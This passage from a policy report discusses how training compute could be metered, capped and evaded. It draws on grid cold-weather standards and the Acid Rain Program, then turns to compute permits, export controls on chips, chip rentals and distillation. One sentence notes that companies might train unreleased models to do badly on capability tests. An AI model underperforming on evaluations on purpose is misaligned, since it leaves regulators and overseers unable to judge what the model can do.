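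A power station's readiness for extreme cold is harder to measure, because the station may not face its worst weather for a decade. In February 2011 a freeze in Texas and the Southwest disabled more than 200 generating units, and operators cut off power to millions of customers. FERC and NERC staff recommended better winter preparation, but NERC issued only voluntary guidance.

In February 2021 a longer freeze, Winter Storm Uri, hit many of the same plants. More than 4.5 million Texas homes and businesses lost power, and the state later counted 246 deaths. Frozen equipment was the largest cause of the failures. The Texas grid's frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for over four minutes. At nine minutes, many more generators would have disconnected and the whole grid might have collapsed.

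NERC then wrote a mandatory standard for generators, EOP-012, in 2022. FERC was still considering it that December when another storm, Elliott, forced utilities in the Southeast to cut off power to some customers. In its *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP-012-2 and Directing Modification* (2024), FERC approved a second version but told NERC to tighten it, partly because the conditions for claiming an exemption were too vague.

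NERC's voting system then delayed the third version of the standard. Two drafts failed in industry ballots, according to T&D World's *NERC Files Proposed Reliability Standard EOP-012-3* (2025), so in January 2025 NERC's board used a special power to proceed without the industry's approval. FERC approved that version in September 2025, and it took effect on October 1, more than fourteen years after the first freeze. Industry engineers know best what a power station can withstand, but they were also voting on costs their employers would have to pay.

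The standard combines a performance-based rule with a management-based one. An owner must use hourly records since 2000 to calculate an extreme cold temperature for each site, defined as the temperature that only 0.2 percent of December to February hours fell below. That is about four hours in an average winter. New units must be able to run for 12 hours at that temperature. Owners must also write cold-weather plans, train their staff and correct the cause when a unit freezes. Compliance depends largely on engineering calculations, because an owner can't easily test a whole power station at the required temperature before the weather gets that cold. Units that comply could still fail in a storm worse than any since 2000.

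### Penalties and results

Congress set the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation per day, and inflation adjustments have since raised it above $1.5 million. In 2009 Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout that cut power to millions of people in Florida. Most penalties are far smaller, and companies report many of the violations themselves.

The absence of another blackout like the one in 2003 is weak evidence that the mandatory standards work. By the rule of three, 19 years without one shows only that such blackouts probably happen less than once every six years or so. The Northeast had two in the 38 years before the standards, so 19 years without one would be quite likely even if the rate had not changed. A smaller cascading blackout in the Southwest cut off about 2.7 million customers in September 2011, while the standards were in force.

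More frequent failures are better evidence of whether grid rules work. Trees growing into major transmission lines set off the 2003 blackout, and blackouts with this cause have become rare since NERC began enforcing a tree-trimming standard. Most power cuts that customers notice start on local lines, which NERC's standards do not cover, so household outage figures are a poor measure of its work.

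Early signs for cold weather are encouraging. Arctic storms in January 2024 and January 2025 disabled many generators, but grid operators did not have to cut off customers to balance supply and demand. Those storms were milder than Uri in Texas, and the state had passed its own winter-preparation law in 2021, so NERC's standard explains at most part of the improvement. To get better evidence, FERC requires NERC to report every two years on whether the standard works and whether NERC's regional bodies enforce it consistently, according to the FERC staff's *Reliability Standard Updates* (2025).

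## Can computing power be metered and capped?

Instruments measure the grid's frequency continuously, so NERC can score its operators every minute. The US government has also used continuous measurement to cap sulfur dioxide emissions from power stations. This cap, the Acid Rain Program, is the best-documented model for a cap on compute.

### A cap on sulfur dioxide

Coal-fired power stations emit sulfur dioxide, which turns into sulfuric acid in the air and falls as acid rain. Early US rules limited the concentration of the gas near the ground. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) describes how utilities responded by building more than 400 tall chimneys, many over 500 feet high. The chimneys lowered local readings but carried the gas tens or hundreds of miles downwind. In 1990 Congress limited the total tonnage emitted instead, so taller chimneys no longer helped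 companies comply.

The program started in 1995 with the 263 most polluting coal units. From 2000 it capped emissions from about 3,200 units at 8.95 million tons a year, half the 1980 level. The government divided the cap into one-ton allowances and gave nearly all of them to the plants for free. A plant must hold one allowance for each ton it emits. Its owner can buy allowances from someone else or cut emissions, for example by using low-sulfur coal or a scrubber (equipment that removes sulfur from the exhaust). Owners can also save spare allowances for later years. According to an EPA document on OMB.report, anyone may open an account and trade, and the EPA holds a yearly auction to give the market a public price.

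Monitors in the chimney record the concentration of sulfur dioxide and the flow of gas every hour, and a computer multiplies the two to get the mass. Units that burn cleaner fuel may use an approved alternative, such as calculating emissions from the fuel used. The EPA found that in 2023 only 16.4 percent of units in a sister program, for pollution that crosses state lines, used continuous monitors for sulfur dioxide, but those monitors measured 99 percent of the emissions. The agency could therefore rely on expensive instruments at a minority of sites.

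Monitors break down, and a company could profit from that if the missing hours counted as zero. eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* requires the owner to fill each gap with a substitute value. Suppose a monitor stops for 30 hours, and reads 400 parts per million (ppm) just before and just after. In its last 720 hours of good readings, the 90th percentile was 500 ppm, the 95th percentile was 550 and the maximum was 700. The highest concentration the plant could possibly produce is 2,000. The substitute depends on how reliable the monitor has been:

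| Share of operating hours with valid readings | Rule for a 30-hour gap | Value for each missing hour |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent or more | 90th percentile | 500 ppm |
| 90 to 95 percent | 95th percentile | 550 ppm |
| 80 to 90 percent | Maximum recent reading | 700 ppm |
| Below 80 percent | Maximum possible concentration | 2,000 ppm |

If the monitor has been reliable and the gap in its readings is short, the owner may fill the gap with the average of the readings on either side, here 400 ppm. Otherwise the owner usually has to hold allowances for more pollution than the plant emitted, and so has a reason to repair the monitor quickly. Southern Water had the opposite incentive, because a visit that found no water to sample counted as a pass.

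A company without enough allowances owes a fixed penalty for every excess ton. Congress set it at $2,000 in 1990 and linked it to inflation. A November 2025 EPA notice lists the penalty as $5,053 for 2025 and $5,200 for 2026. The company must pay without waiting for the EPA to ask, and it must also surrender extra allowances.

In the 1990s an allowance usually cost less than $250. A company that saved $250 by not buying one risked having to repay it plus a $2,000 penalty. By the formula applied earlier to Edison and Southern Water, the company would profit only if the EPA had less than an 11 percent chance of catching it, compared with a threshold of about 70 percent for the two utilities.

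Compliance has been almost perfect. EPA's *Program Compliance and Market Activity* reports that every facility in the program held enough allowances in 2022 to cover its reported emissions. This finding is reliable only if the emissions monitors are accurate, and the EPA requires regular tests of them.

### What the cap achieved

Power stations emitted 15.9 million tons of sulfur dioxide in 1990 and 10.2 million in 2004, although they generated 25 percent more electricity from coal in 2004. Emissions fell to the cap in 2007 and to 5.1 million tons in 2010. EPA's *Power Sector Programs Progress Report* (2024) gives 852,000 tons for 2022, 93 percent less than in 1995.

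The cap was not responsible for all of this. By 2010 emissions were far below it, and stricter rules applied to many of the same plants. EPA's *Program Basics* also credits trends in the power industry, where cheap natural gas has replaced much of the coal. Schmalensee and Stavins cite an earlier cause, the deregulation of railroads between 1976 and 1980, which made it cheaper to ship low-sulfur coal from Wyoming and Montana to plants in the East.

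Economists estimate that the cap program cost at least 15 percent less, and perhaps 90 percent less, than rules that prescribed the means of compliance would have. The range is wide because they had to model rules that Congress never adopted, and they made different assumptions about those rules.

Congress had no credible estimate of the damage on which to base the cap, so it chose a cut large enough to satisfy environmental groups but short of the point where further cuts became much more expensive. Lakes and forests recovered slowly, but the cap brought a health benefit nobody had anticipated, because sulfur dioxide also forms fine particles that damage people's lungs and hearts. Later studies estimated annual benefits of $59 billion to $116 billion, more than 95 percent of them from better health, against costs of $0.5 billion to $2 billion.

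Trading in emissions allowances virtually collapsed after court decisions and new regulations changed what the allowances were worth. Companies that had cut emissions early and saved their allowances saw them lose much of their value. Anyone who invests in a tradable permit faces the same risk.

### Counting the operations in a training run

Compute has no chimney, but a developer can calculate how much of it a training run uses. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition for every parameter the model uses. It then works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as many operations again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

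training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Only the active parameters count, because many large models use just a fraction of their parameters on any one token. Take a model with 200 billion active parameters (2 × 10¹¹) and 40 trillion tokens of training text (4 × 10¹³):

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations

This first stage is called pre-training. Developers then usually train the model further, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as writing software and a program scores the attempts. Suppose this later training takes another 6 × 10²⁵ operations, bringing the total to 1.08 × 10²⁶. The model then exceeds a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations only if the law counts the later training.

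Even under a rule that counts later training, a developer could claim that only the learning step of reinforcement learning is training. The model first generates an attempt, at about two operations per parameter per token, and then learns from it, at about six. Generating attempts is technically inference, and it takes a quarter of the later compute if the developer uses each attempt once.

| What the rule counts | Total operations | Above 10²⁶? |
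|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 4.8 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Pre-training and the learning steps of reinforcement learning | 9.3 × 10²⁵ | No |
| The same, plus generating the attempts | 1.08 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| The same, plus abandoned training runs of 2 × 10²⁵ | 1.28 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

Engineers have not settled on one of these rules. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, published compute estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run. It adds that many later enhancements improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a twentyfold increase, while using far less compute. Pre-training compute alone is therefore a poor guide to what the finished model can do.

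*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes the broadest count. It would cover everything the developer spends on the project, including abandoned runs, producing training data and training any "teacher" model whose outputs the new model learns from. The paper cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model. That figure left out the cost of R1, a more powerful model that DeepSeek used as a teacher. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, has recommended a narrower count that excludes abandoned branches and repeated computations. Casper and colleagues think such exclusions would let developers move much of their work into exempt categories.

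Casper and colleagues allow two exemptions. A developer need not count the compute behind an open model or dataset that it downloads for free, since anyone else could download it too. A regulator could still count anything the same developer had released in the previous six months or so, to stop a company from publishing a half-finished model and then continuing from it. Work done only to reduce risks to society, such as removing child abuse images from training data, would also be exempt, so that developers are not penalized for safety work. Because developers would have a reason to label other work as safety work, Casper and colleagues would require an itemized report that justifies each exemption and estimate, which auditors could check.

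They also suggest a separate threshold for cost. Text written by people is expensive but uses no compute, while text generated by a model is cheap but uses a lot, so a developer could lower one measure by raising the other. A sulfur monitor's reading does not depend on such choices. Most of the hard decisions in compute accounting, as in financial accounting, are about what belongs to the project.

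### Checking the count against the hardware

An auditor can check the developer's figure by working out what the chips could have done. Suppose the developer used 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume they reach 40 percent of that speed, a typical rate for a large run:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

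(1.08 × 10²⁶) ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.7 million seconds, or about 31 days

If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site draws 140 megawatts and uses about 105 gigawatt-hours over the run, roughly what 10,000 American homes use in a year. A developer's claim to have trained this model on 10,000 chips in a month would therefore be false.

The check is too coarse to settle a close case. The same chips, dates and electricity bill would mean 8.1 × 10²⁵ operations at 30 percent utilization, which is below the threshold, and 1.35 × 10²⁶ at 50 percent, which is above it. Many chips can also perform twice as many operations a second with less precise numbers, so the auditor has to know which number format the developer used. An auditor can use a power meter to detect a false claim about the scale of a run, but has to get the exact count from the developer's own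 records.

Christoph is more confident in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a February 2026 article for the World Economic Forum. He observes that cloud companies already meter, log and bill compute by the hour for each chip, and compares this to measuring carbon at a smokestack. Bills give an auditor a record kept by someone other than the developer. But they count hours of chip time, so the utilization rate remains unknown, and the largest developers own some of the data centers they use.

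*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how governments could add stronger checks over time. At first, companies would notify the government before starting a large training run. Later, the largest data centers would send auditors anonymized reports on how their chips were being used. Eventually, inspectors would visit to check that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

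Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor would send a cryptographic problem to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported run, though the auditor learns nothing about the work. The auditor would need few checks. If a company declared 100,000 chips idle but was secretly using a tenth of them, 30 random challenges would have a 96 percent chance of reaching at least one busy chip. The auditor would first need a complete list of the chips, so Belfield also wants a registry that gives each one a unique number.

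These methods are at very different stages:

| Evidence | What it could confirm | How mature it is |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's training records | The number of parameters, tokens and operations | In use for the developer's own planning; no agreed audit standard |
| Cloud bills and chip purchases | The most compute a developer could have used | In use for business; no routine use by regulators |
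| Electricity meters | The approximate size and dates of a run | Mature instruments, but new to this purpose |
| Auditors inside the company | Whether the work on the chips matches the company's description | Early and voluntary |
| Cryptographic proofs from software | That a chip ran a stated program, without revealing the data | Parts exist commercially; not proven for audits of whole training runs |
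| Random challenges, tamper checks and taps on network cables | Whether chips are busy, and on what kind of work | Mostly proposals and research |

A regulator that wanted to start soon would have to rely on the first four. It could borrow the Acid Rain Program's rule for missing data and assume that every chip ran at full speed whenever the logs were missing. In the example, a week without logs would count as 6 × 10²⁵ operations instead of the 2.4 × 10²⁵ the chips probably performed, so a developer would have little to gain from losing its records.

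The small number of companies involved would also make computing power easier to meter and cap. Belfield expected that a regulator would have to watch only five to ten companies, because almost nobody else can afford a frontier training run. By comparison, the Acid Rain Program covers more than 1,100 power plants.

### A threshold is not a cap

Governments already use compute in law, but only to decide who has extra duties. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, protect it from theft, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The total includes operations used for fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and for generating artificial training data. The example model would exceed the threshold on pre-training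 alone. The European Commission can raise or lower the threshold without a new law.

In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It set a lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's governor had vetoed a bill, SB 1047, that also used 10²⁶, but in 2025 he signed a narrower one, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. Its definition of a frontier model uses 10²⁶ operations and expressly counts reinforcement learning and other later training, so the example model would probably qualify. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold.

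None of these laws limits the size of the models a company may train. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends that approach. It treats compute as a useful first filter, because a developer can estimate it before training and an auditor can verify it afterwards, but not as a precise measure of harm. Small models can be dangerous too. When researchers reversed the goal of MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program, to make it look for toxic molecules, it found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, also needed very little compute compared with a frontier language model.

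That imprecision is acceptable in a threshold. If the threshold catches a harmless model, the developer writes some reports and runs some tests. The same mistake under a cap would prevent the developer from building the model, so a developer just above the line would have good reason to contest every item in the count. When the consequence is only a report, a government can set lower thresholds to catch small but risky models, as Biden's order did for biological models. A government would have to be much surer where to put each limit if it were a cap.

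Some proposals would ban training above a second compute threshold, higher than the existing ones, with exceptions for an international research consortium or for developers with strong evidence of safety. A fixed cap is simple to state, but it would treat careful and careless developers alike, and its effect would change as developers learned to get more from the same compute.

### Compute permits weighted by risk

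Christoph's design tries to reward careful developers. It would adapt emissions trading to AI in these steps:

1. A regulator decides which training runs are "high-stakes", using compute and other signs of capability.
2. It sets a cap on the total compute for all such runs in a given period.
3. Developers obtain permits, measured in units of compute. The regulator could auction them.
4. Independent evaluators assess each developer's safeguards and the risk of misuse. The result becomes a multiplier, which raises or lowers the number of permits the developer needs.
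5. Developers buy and sell permits among themselves.
6. The regulator audits runs at random and imposes penalties that increase with repeated violations.

Christoph gives no figures, but the example run shows how the multiplier would work. Suppose a permit covers 10²⁴ operations and costs $1 million. The run of 1.08 × 10²⁶ operations would need 108 permits at a multiplier of 1. A developer with strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.8 would need about 86, costing $86 million. One with weak safeguards and a multiplier of 1.5 would need 162, costing $162 million. The second developer could save up to $76 million by matching the first one's safeguards, so it would pay for them if they cost less than that.

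Research on the Acid Rain Program gives this idea some support. A ton of sulfur dioxide does more harm upwind of a large city than in an empty region, but each allowance covers one ton emitted anywhere. Schmalensee and Stavins cite a 2009 study suggesting that trading ratios based on damage could have produced larger benefits. Regulators could use data on wind, population and illness to set such ratios. Evaluators have no comparable data on how much a given safeguard reduces the risk from an AI model.

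Christoph prefers compute as a metric because judgments about a model's capabilities are subjective, but under his design those judgments would set the multiplier and so determine what a developer pays. The judgments would also affect the cap. If evaluators gave every developer a multiplier of 0.5, the same number of permits would cover twice as much actual compute. A regulator could prevent this by making the multipliers average 1, but then one developer's improvement would raise the cost for the others.

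Timing is another difficulty. The Acid Rain Program compares emissions with allowances after each year ends, which works because one excess ton does little harm and a company can make up for it later. If a single training run could produce a dangerous model, a penalty after the run might be too late, so the regulator would have to check permits before training starts, when evaluators can judge only the developer's plans and earlier models.

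A permit market with five to ten buyers might not work well. The Acid Rain Program covered more than a thousand plants, so no company could easily corner the supply of allowances. But a rich AI company might buy extra permits to keep a rival from training, so the regulator would probably have to limit how many one company could hold.

Christoph admits some of the limits. He writes that "compute is not harm" and proposes permits as one layer alongside evaluations and incident reports. He expects developers to split work to stay below the threshold, and worries that governments could use the monitoring to spy on private research. He also concedes that carbon markets took years to calibrate. The EU issued too many permits after it launched its carbon market in 2005, and prices crashed. Emissions covered by the market have since fallen by about 47 percent. Regulators had time to correct the oversupply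 of permits because carbon dioxide does its damage over decades, and they might have less time with AI.

He would spend some of the auction revenue on auditors and testing facilities in countries that lack them. Developers could benefit too, if countries agreed to accept one another's audits.

### Minimum shares for customers and safety

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes regulating how companies use their compute rather than the total amount they have. The group forecasts AI development and worries most about the period when AI systems do most AI research themselves. It offers four options for slowing AI research in that period. The simplest is a temporary pause, in which companies would have to use all their compute to serve outside customers. Another option would limit the capability of the models that companies use for research, and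 a third would limit the risk a company creates.

The remaining option would require a company to devote at least 70 percent of its compute to inference for outside customers and at least 25 percent to safety research that it publishes. That leaves up to 5 percent for making its models more capable, including experiments and training. The company could still earn money from its existing models, which makes the rule less costly than a pause.

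Auditors would work inside each company with the access of a privileged employee and check that the "outside" work was really for customers. Otherwise a company could pay another firm to generate training data with the company's model, then buy the data back. The rule would ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on their customers' data. The group thinks interviews with employees and protection for whistleblowers might suffice if the penalties were harsh enough. The Edison and Southern Water cases support relying on insiders, since letters and emails from inside each company exposed the false data.

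The safety share needs a different check, because much research makes a model both safer and more capable, and an outsider may not be able to separate the two. Casper and colleagues would require the developer to justify each claim that work is only for safety. AI Futures Project would instead require the developer to publish the results and code. A company would then have little reason to use this compute for capabilities research, because it would pay the full cost and share the benefit with all its competitors.

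Requiring a company to publish everything could also make its safety research less relevant, because researchers may avoid working with its best models and code. The group would let companies withhold some details, such as a model's architecture, and let researchers ask the auditors for further exceptions. It would begin with a share of about 5 percent, small enough to do little harm if all of it went into capabilities, and raise it to 25 percent once the rules worked.

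The group modelled the effect of these shares starting when AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median forecasts of when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030. The model assumes that the published safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would, so the effective share for capabilities is 10 percent. Progress slows in the model, but most of the extra time comes while AI is still relatively weak. The group would rather have that time later, when it thinks the danger is greatest and stronger AI could also help with safety research. Its alternative, barring companies from using any model less than about nine months old for AI research, would slow progress less at first and more later.

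A minimum share also doesn't limit how much computing power a company can use for capabilities as it grows. A company with 100,000 chips could use 5,000 of them for capabilities, and at that rate the example run would take about 625 days instead of 31. If the company grew to a million chips, the same share would give it 50,000, and the run would take about two months. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that the compute used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold each year from 2010 to 2024. If a company's total compute grew that fast, it would make up for a cut in its capabilities share from 50 percent to 5 percent in about a year and a half. A regulator would have to keep lowering the share or add a limit on the number of operations.

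The group acknowledges other gaps. Companies might generate a large stock of training data before a pause and use it when the pause ended. Their engineers would also keep making models more efficient to run, which no inference rule prevents. The government would need to measure the capabilities of unreleased models to find out whether the shares were working, and companies might train those models to do badly on the tests. The group wrote the proposals in about a week and describes them as tentative.

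It also predicts that a purely American rule would gain only limited time. It estimates that Chinese developers would catch up in about a year if American companies stopped completely. It argues that a slowdown would still be worthwhile, partly because Chinese companies learn from American models and might steal better ones.

The group prefers, in principle, to assess each company's overall risk, but fixed shares are harder for a government to abuse. They apply equally to every company, and an official who took a bribe to overlook a violation would have to contradict the compute records. IFP, a Washington think tank, has proposed a more conditional version. The government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research could create severe risks and set thresholds for them. Only companies that crossed a threshold would face incentives to move compute and staff into serving customers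 or into research on safety and society's defenses.

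## How would developers get round a compute limit?

No law yet caps training compute, so nobody has had to evade one. The closest precedent is US export control. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has set numerical limits on AI chips. Companies need a license, which BIS can refuse, to export chips above those limits to China and some other countries.

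### Chips designed to pass the limits

The main metric is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations a second × number of bits in each operation

Nvidia's A100 chip performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 312 × 16 = 4,992. It is twice as fast on less precise 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. Multiplying by the number of bits prevents a manufacturer from changing a chip's TPP by quoting its speed in a different number format.

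The 2022 limits covered a chip only if it had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, the rate given in Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). The second condition mattered because a large training run needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers. They were as fast at arithmetic as the A100 and H100, but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second.

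A year later the bureau changed the limits to catch chips that had passed the old ones but were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications. It dropped the data rate and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Without a density limit, a manufacturer could have divided one powerful chip into several small ones that each passed. A data center chip now needed a license if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. Export Compliance Daily lists the limits for a second, weaker group of chips as a TPP of at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

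Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Data exchange (gigabytes a second) | 2022 limits | 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Over | Over |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | Under | Over |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 19 | 900 | Over | Over |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 19 | 400 | Under | Over |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | Under | Under |

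The first redesign, the H800, did little to hold back Chinese customers. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. The second, the H20, held them back much more because it has only 15 percent of the H100's TPP. The revised metric was therefore clearly better than the original, but it still measured only arithmetic. The H20 moves data to and from its memory slightly faster than the H100 does, and memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed when a chip runs a finished model. The government required a license for the H20 in April 2025, then began to allow sales again that summer.

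Politics has since influenced chip exports to China more than performance thresholds have. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, which has about the same TPP as the H100, to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites licensing records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

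### Smuggled and rented chips

Some buyers ignored the limits altogether. In October 2025 a Texas businessman and his company pleaded guilty in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. The total amount of smuggling is much less certain, because little is known about where chips go after their first sale. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024.

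The largest recent case is a still unproven allegation that Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, helped provide restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce Department agents investigated it for months before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List of organizations that need a license to receive controlled goods.

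Chinese companies could also rent computing power, which was apparently legal. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became leading importers of AI chips, as data centers there sold computing time to customers in China.

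Under an interim rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, a supplier needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that gives companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centers networked to work as a unit count together, and that the rule also applies when an operator starts serving such customers after installing the chips. Operators already above the limit have until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

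At 40 percent of full speed, 750 chips perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. They would need 11 years for the example run of 1.08 × 10²⁶ operations, but about 13 months for a run of 10²⁵. The limit would therefore prevent frontier training at one site but leave a customer enough compute to adapt an existing model or run one heavily.

The bureau now relies on other companies to identify the customers. Suppliers must ask whether a data center's customers have Chinese owners, and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A license is also necessary when a data center uses the chips to train models for a restricted company, so the company cannot avoid the requirement by hiring someone else to train its models.

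Courts may have to decide whether BIS can restrict the rental of remote access to advanced AI chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. BIS now claims that its 2023 rule already prohibited supplying chips for such rentals.

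### Why a fixed limit weakens

A developer does not have to evade a limit on training compute if it can wait. Researchers keep finding better model designs, training methods and data, so each level of capability takes less compute to reach every year. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that needs C operations today will need this many after t years:

C ÷ gᵗ

For a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today:

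| Years from now | Operations needed if g = 3 | Operations needed if g = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, estimated that the compute language models need to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Their 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5 to 14 months, or a factor of 5.3 down to 1.8 a year. At those rates, the capability in the table could need from 3.6 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵ operations after two years. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested a factor of about 4 a year. A factor of 6 is slightly above the fast end of Epoch's range.

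Even the range may understate the uncertainty. In 2025, another group of researchers tested individual improvements and found that most of the gain since 2012 came from changes that help large models much more than small ones. If so, developers who train small models gain less each year than the average. Epoch's estimate also covers pre-training but not the later reinforcement learning that now contributes much of a model's ability.

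Outside estimates put the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. DeepSeek released V3, a generally stronger model, 21 months later. V3 uses 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the formula used earlier and puts it below the threshold. Part of the difference came from R1, the teacher model that this figure leaves out.

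### Inference and borrowed outputs

A developer can keep its training run under the limit and let the finished model work longer on each task. The model may write out a long chain of reasoning, or make a hundred attempts and have a program pick the best. Epoch estimated in 2023 that a developer could often cut training compute by a factor of about 10 by using 10 to 100 times as much compute for each answer. That would be expensive for a chatbot with millions of users, but perhaps worth it for a few hard problems, such as finding a flaw in a bank's software.

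An auditor would find nothing unusual in the records of the training run. Cloud bills and electricity meters would show that chips were busy, but not whether they were answering a million customers or working on one problem. The November rule largely avoids this difficulty because it limits how many chips a customer can access, whatever the customer does with them. Its main exception is for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, and an operator must file with the bureau to claim the exception.

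A developer can also train a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. Training a student with 20 billion active parameters on 5 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10²³ operations, less than a hundredth of a 10²⁶ threshold. The student will usually be weaker than its teacher, but may come close on the tasks the developer chose. Casper and colleagues would add the teacher's training compute to the student's total, which works if the regulator knows which model was the teacher.

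The company that owns the teacher model is best placed to detect distillation, because it keeps records of its customers' requests. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. A regulator could require companies to report such activity. But if the teacher is an open model, a developer can download it and run it privately, and nobody else would see the requests.

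### Splitting the work

Toner and Fist, who led workshops on AI regulation for two Washington research centers, compare compute thresholds with a rule in US banking. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers divide a large sum into smaller deposits. If the compute threshold were 10²⁶ operations, a developer could likewise stop its run at 9 × 10²⁵ and sell the model to a second company, which could train it for another 9 × 10²⁵ without either company reaching the threshold.

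Congress made it a crime to split bank deposits to avoid triggering a report. It could treat compute similarly by counting a model's whole history and the compute of affiliated companies. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would regulate the largest AI developers, would do part of this. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says the count covers the original training run and any later substantial modification. A regulator could discover most splits between companies from contracts, payments and ownership records, because one company has to hand the model to the other.

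Splitting a run among sites is harder, since the chips must exchange data over long distances, but developers are getting better at it. The chips are easy to count if one operator runs all the sites. But a customer who rented 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators would apparently stay under the November limit at every site, and no single operator would see the total. If the customer joined the sites into one run, BIS could argue that they had become linked. To discover the arrangement, BIS would need all the operators to report their large customers to the same office.

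Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article from soon after the 2024 veto of SB 1047, argues that secret training is very unlikely because a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model would have to lie to the government with a good chance of getting caught. The argument is plausible for a well-known start-up. But Volkswagen had far more to lose and lied for seven years, so the argument depends on the chance of detection being high.

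### Moving abroad

A developer might train in a country with no limit. The trade in rented chips shows that this can happen on a large scale within a few years. That trade was fairly visible, because a few companies make almost all the advanced chips and customs records showed them arriving in Southeast Asia. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Nvidia has announced that it will require some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are.

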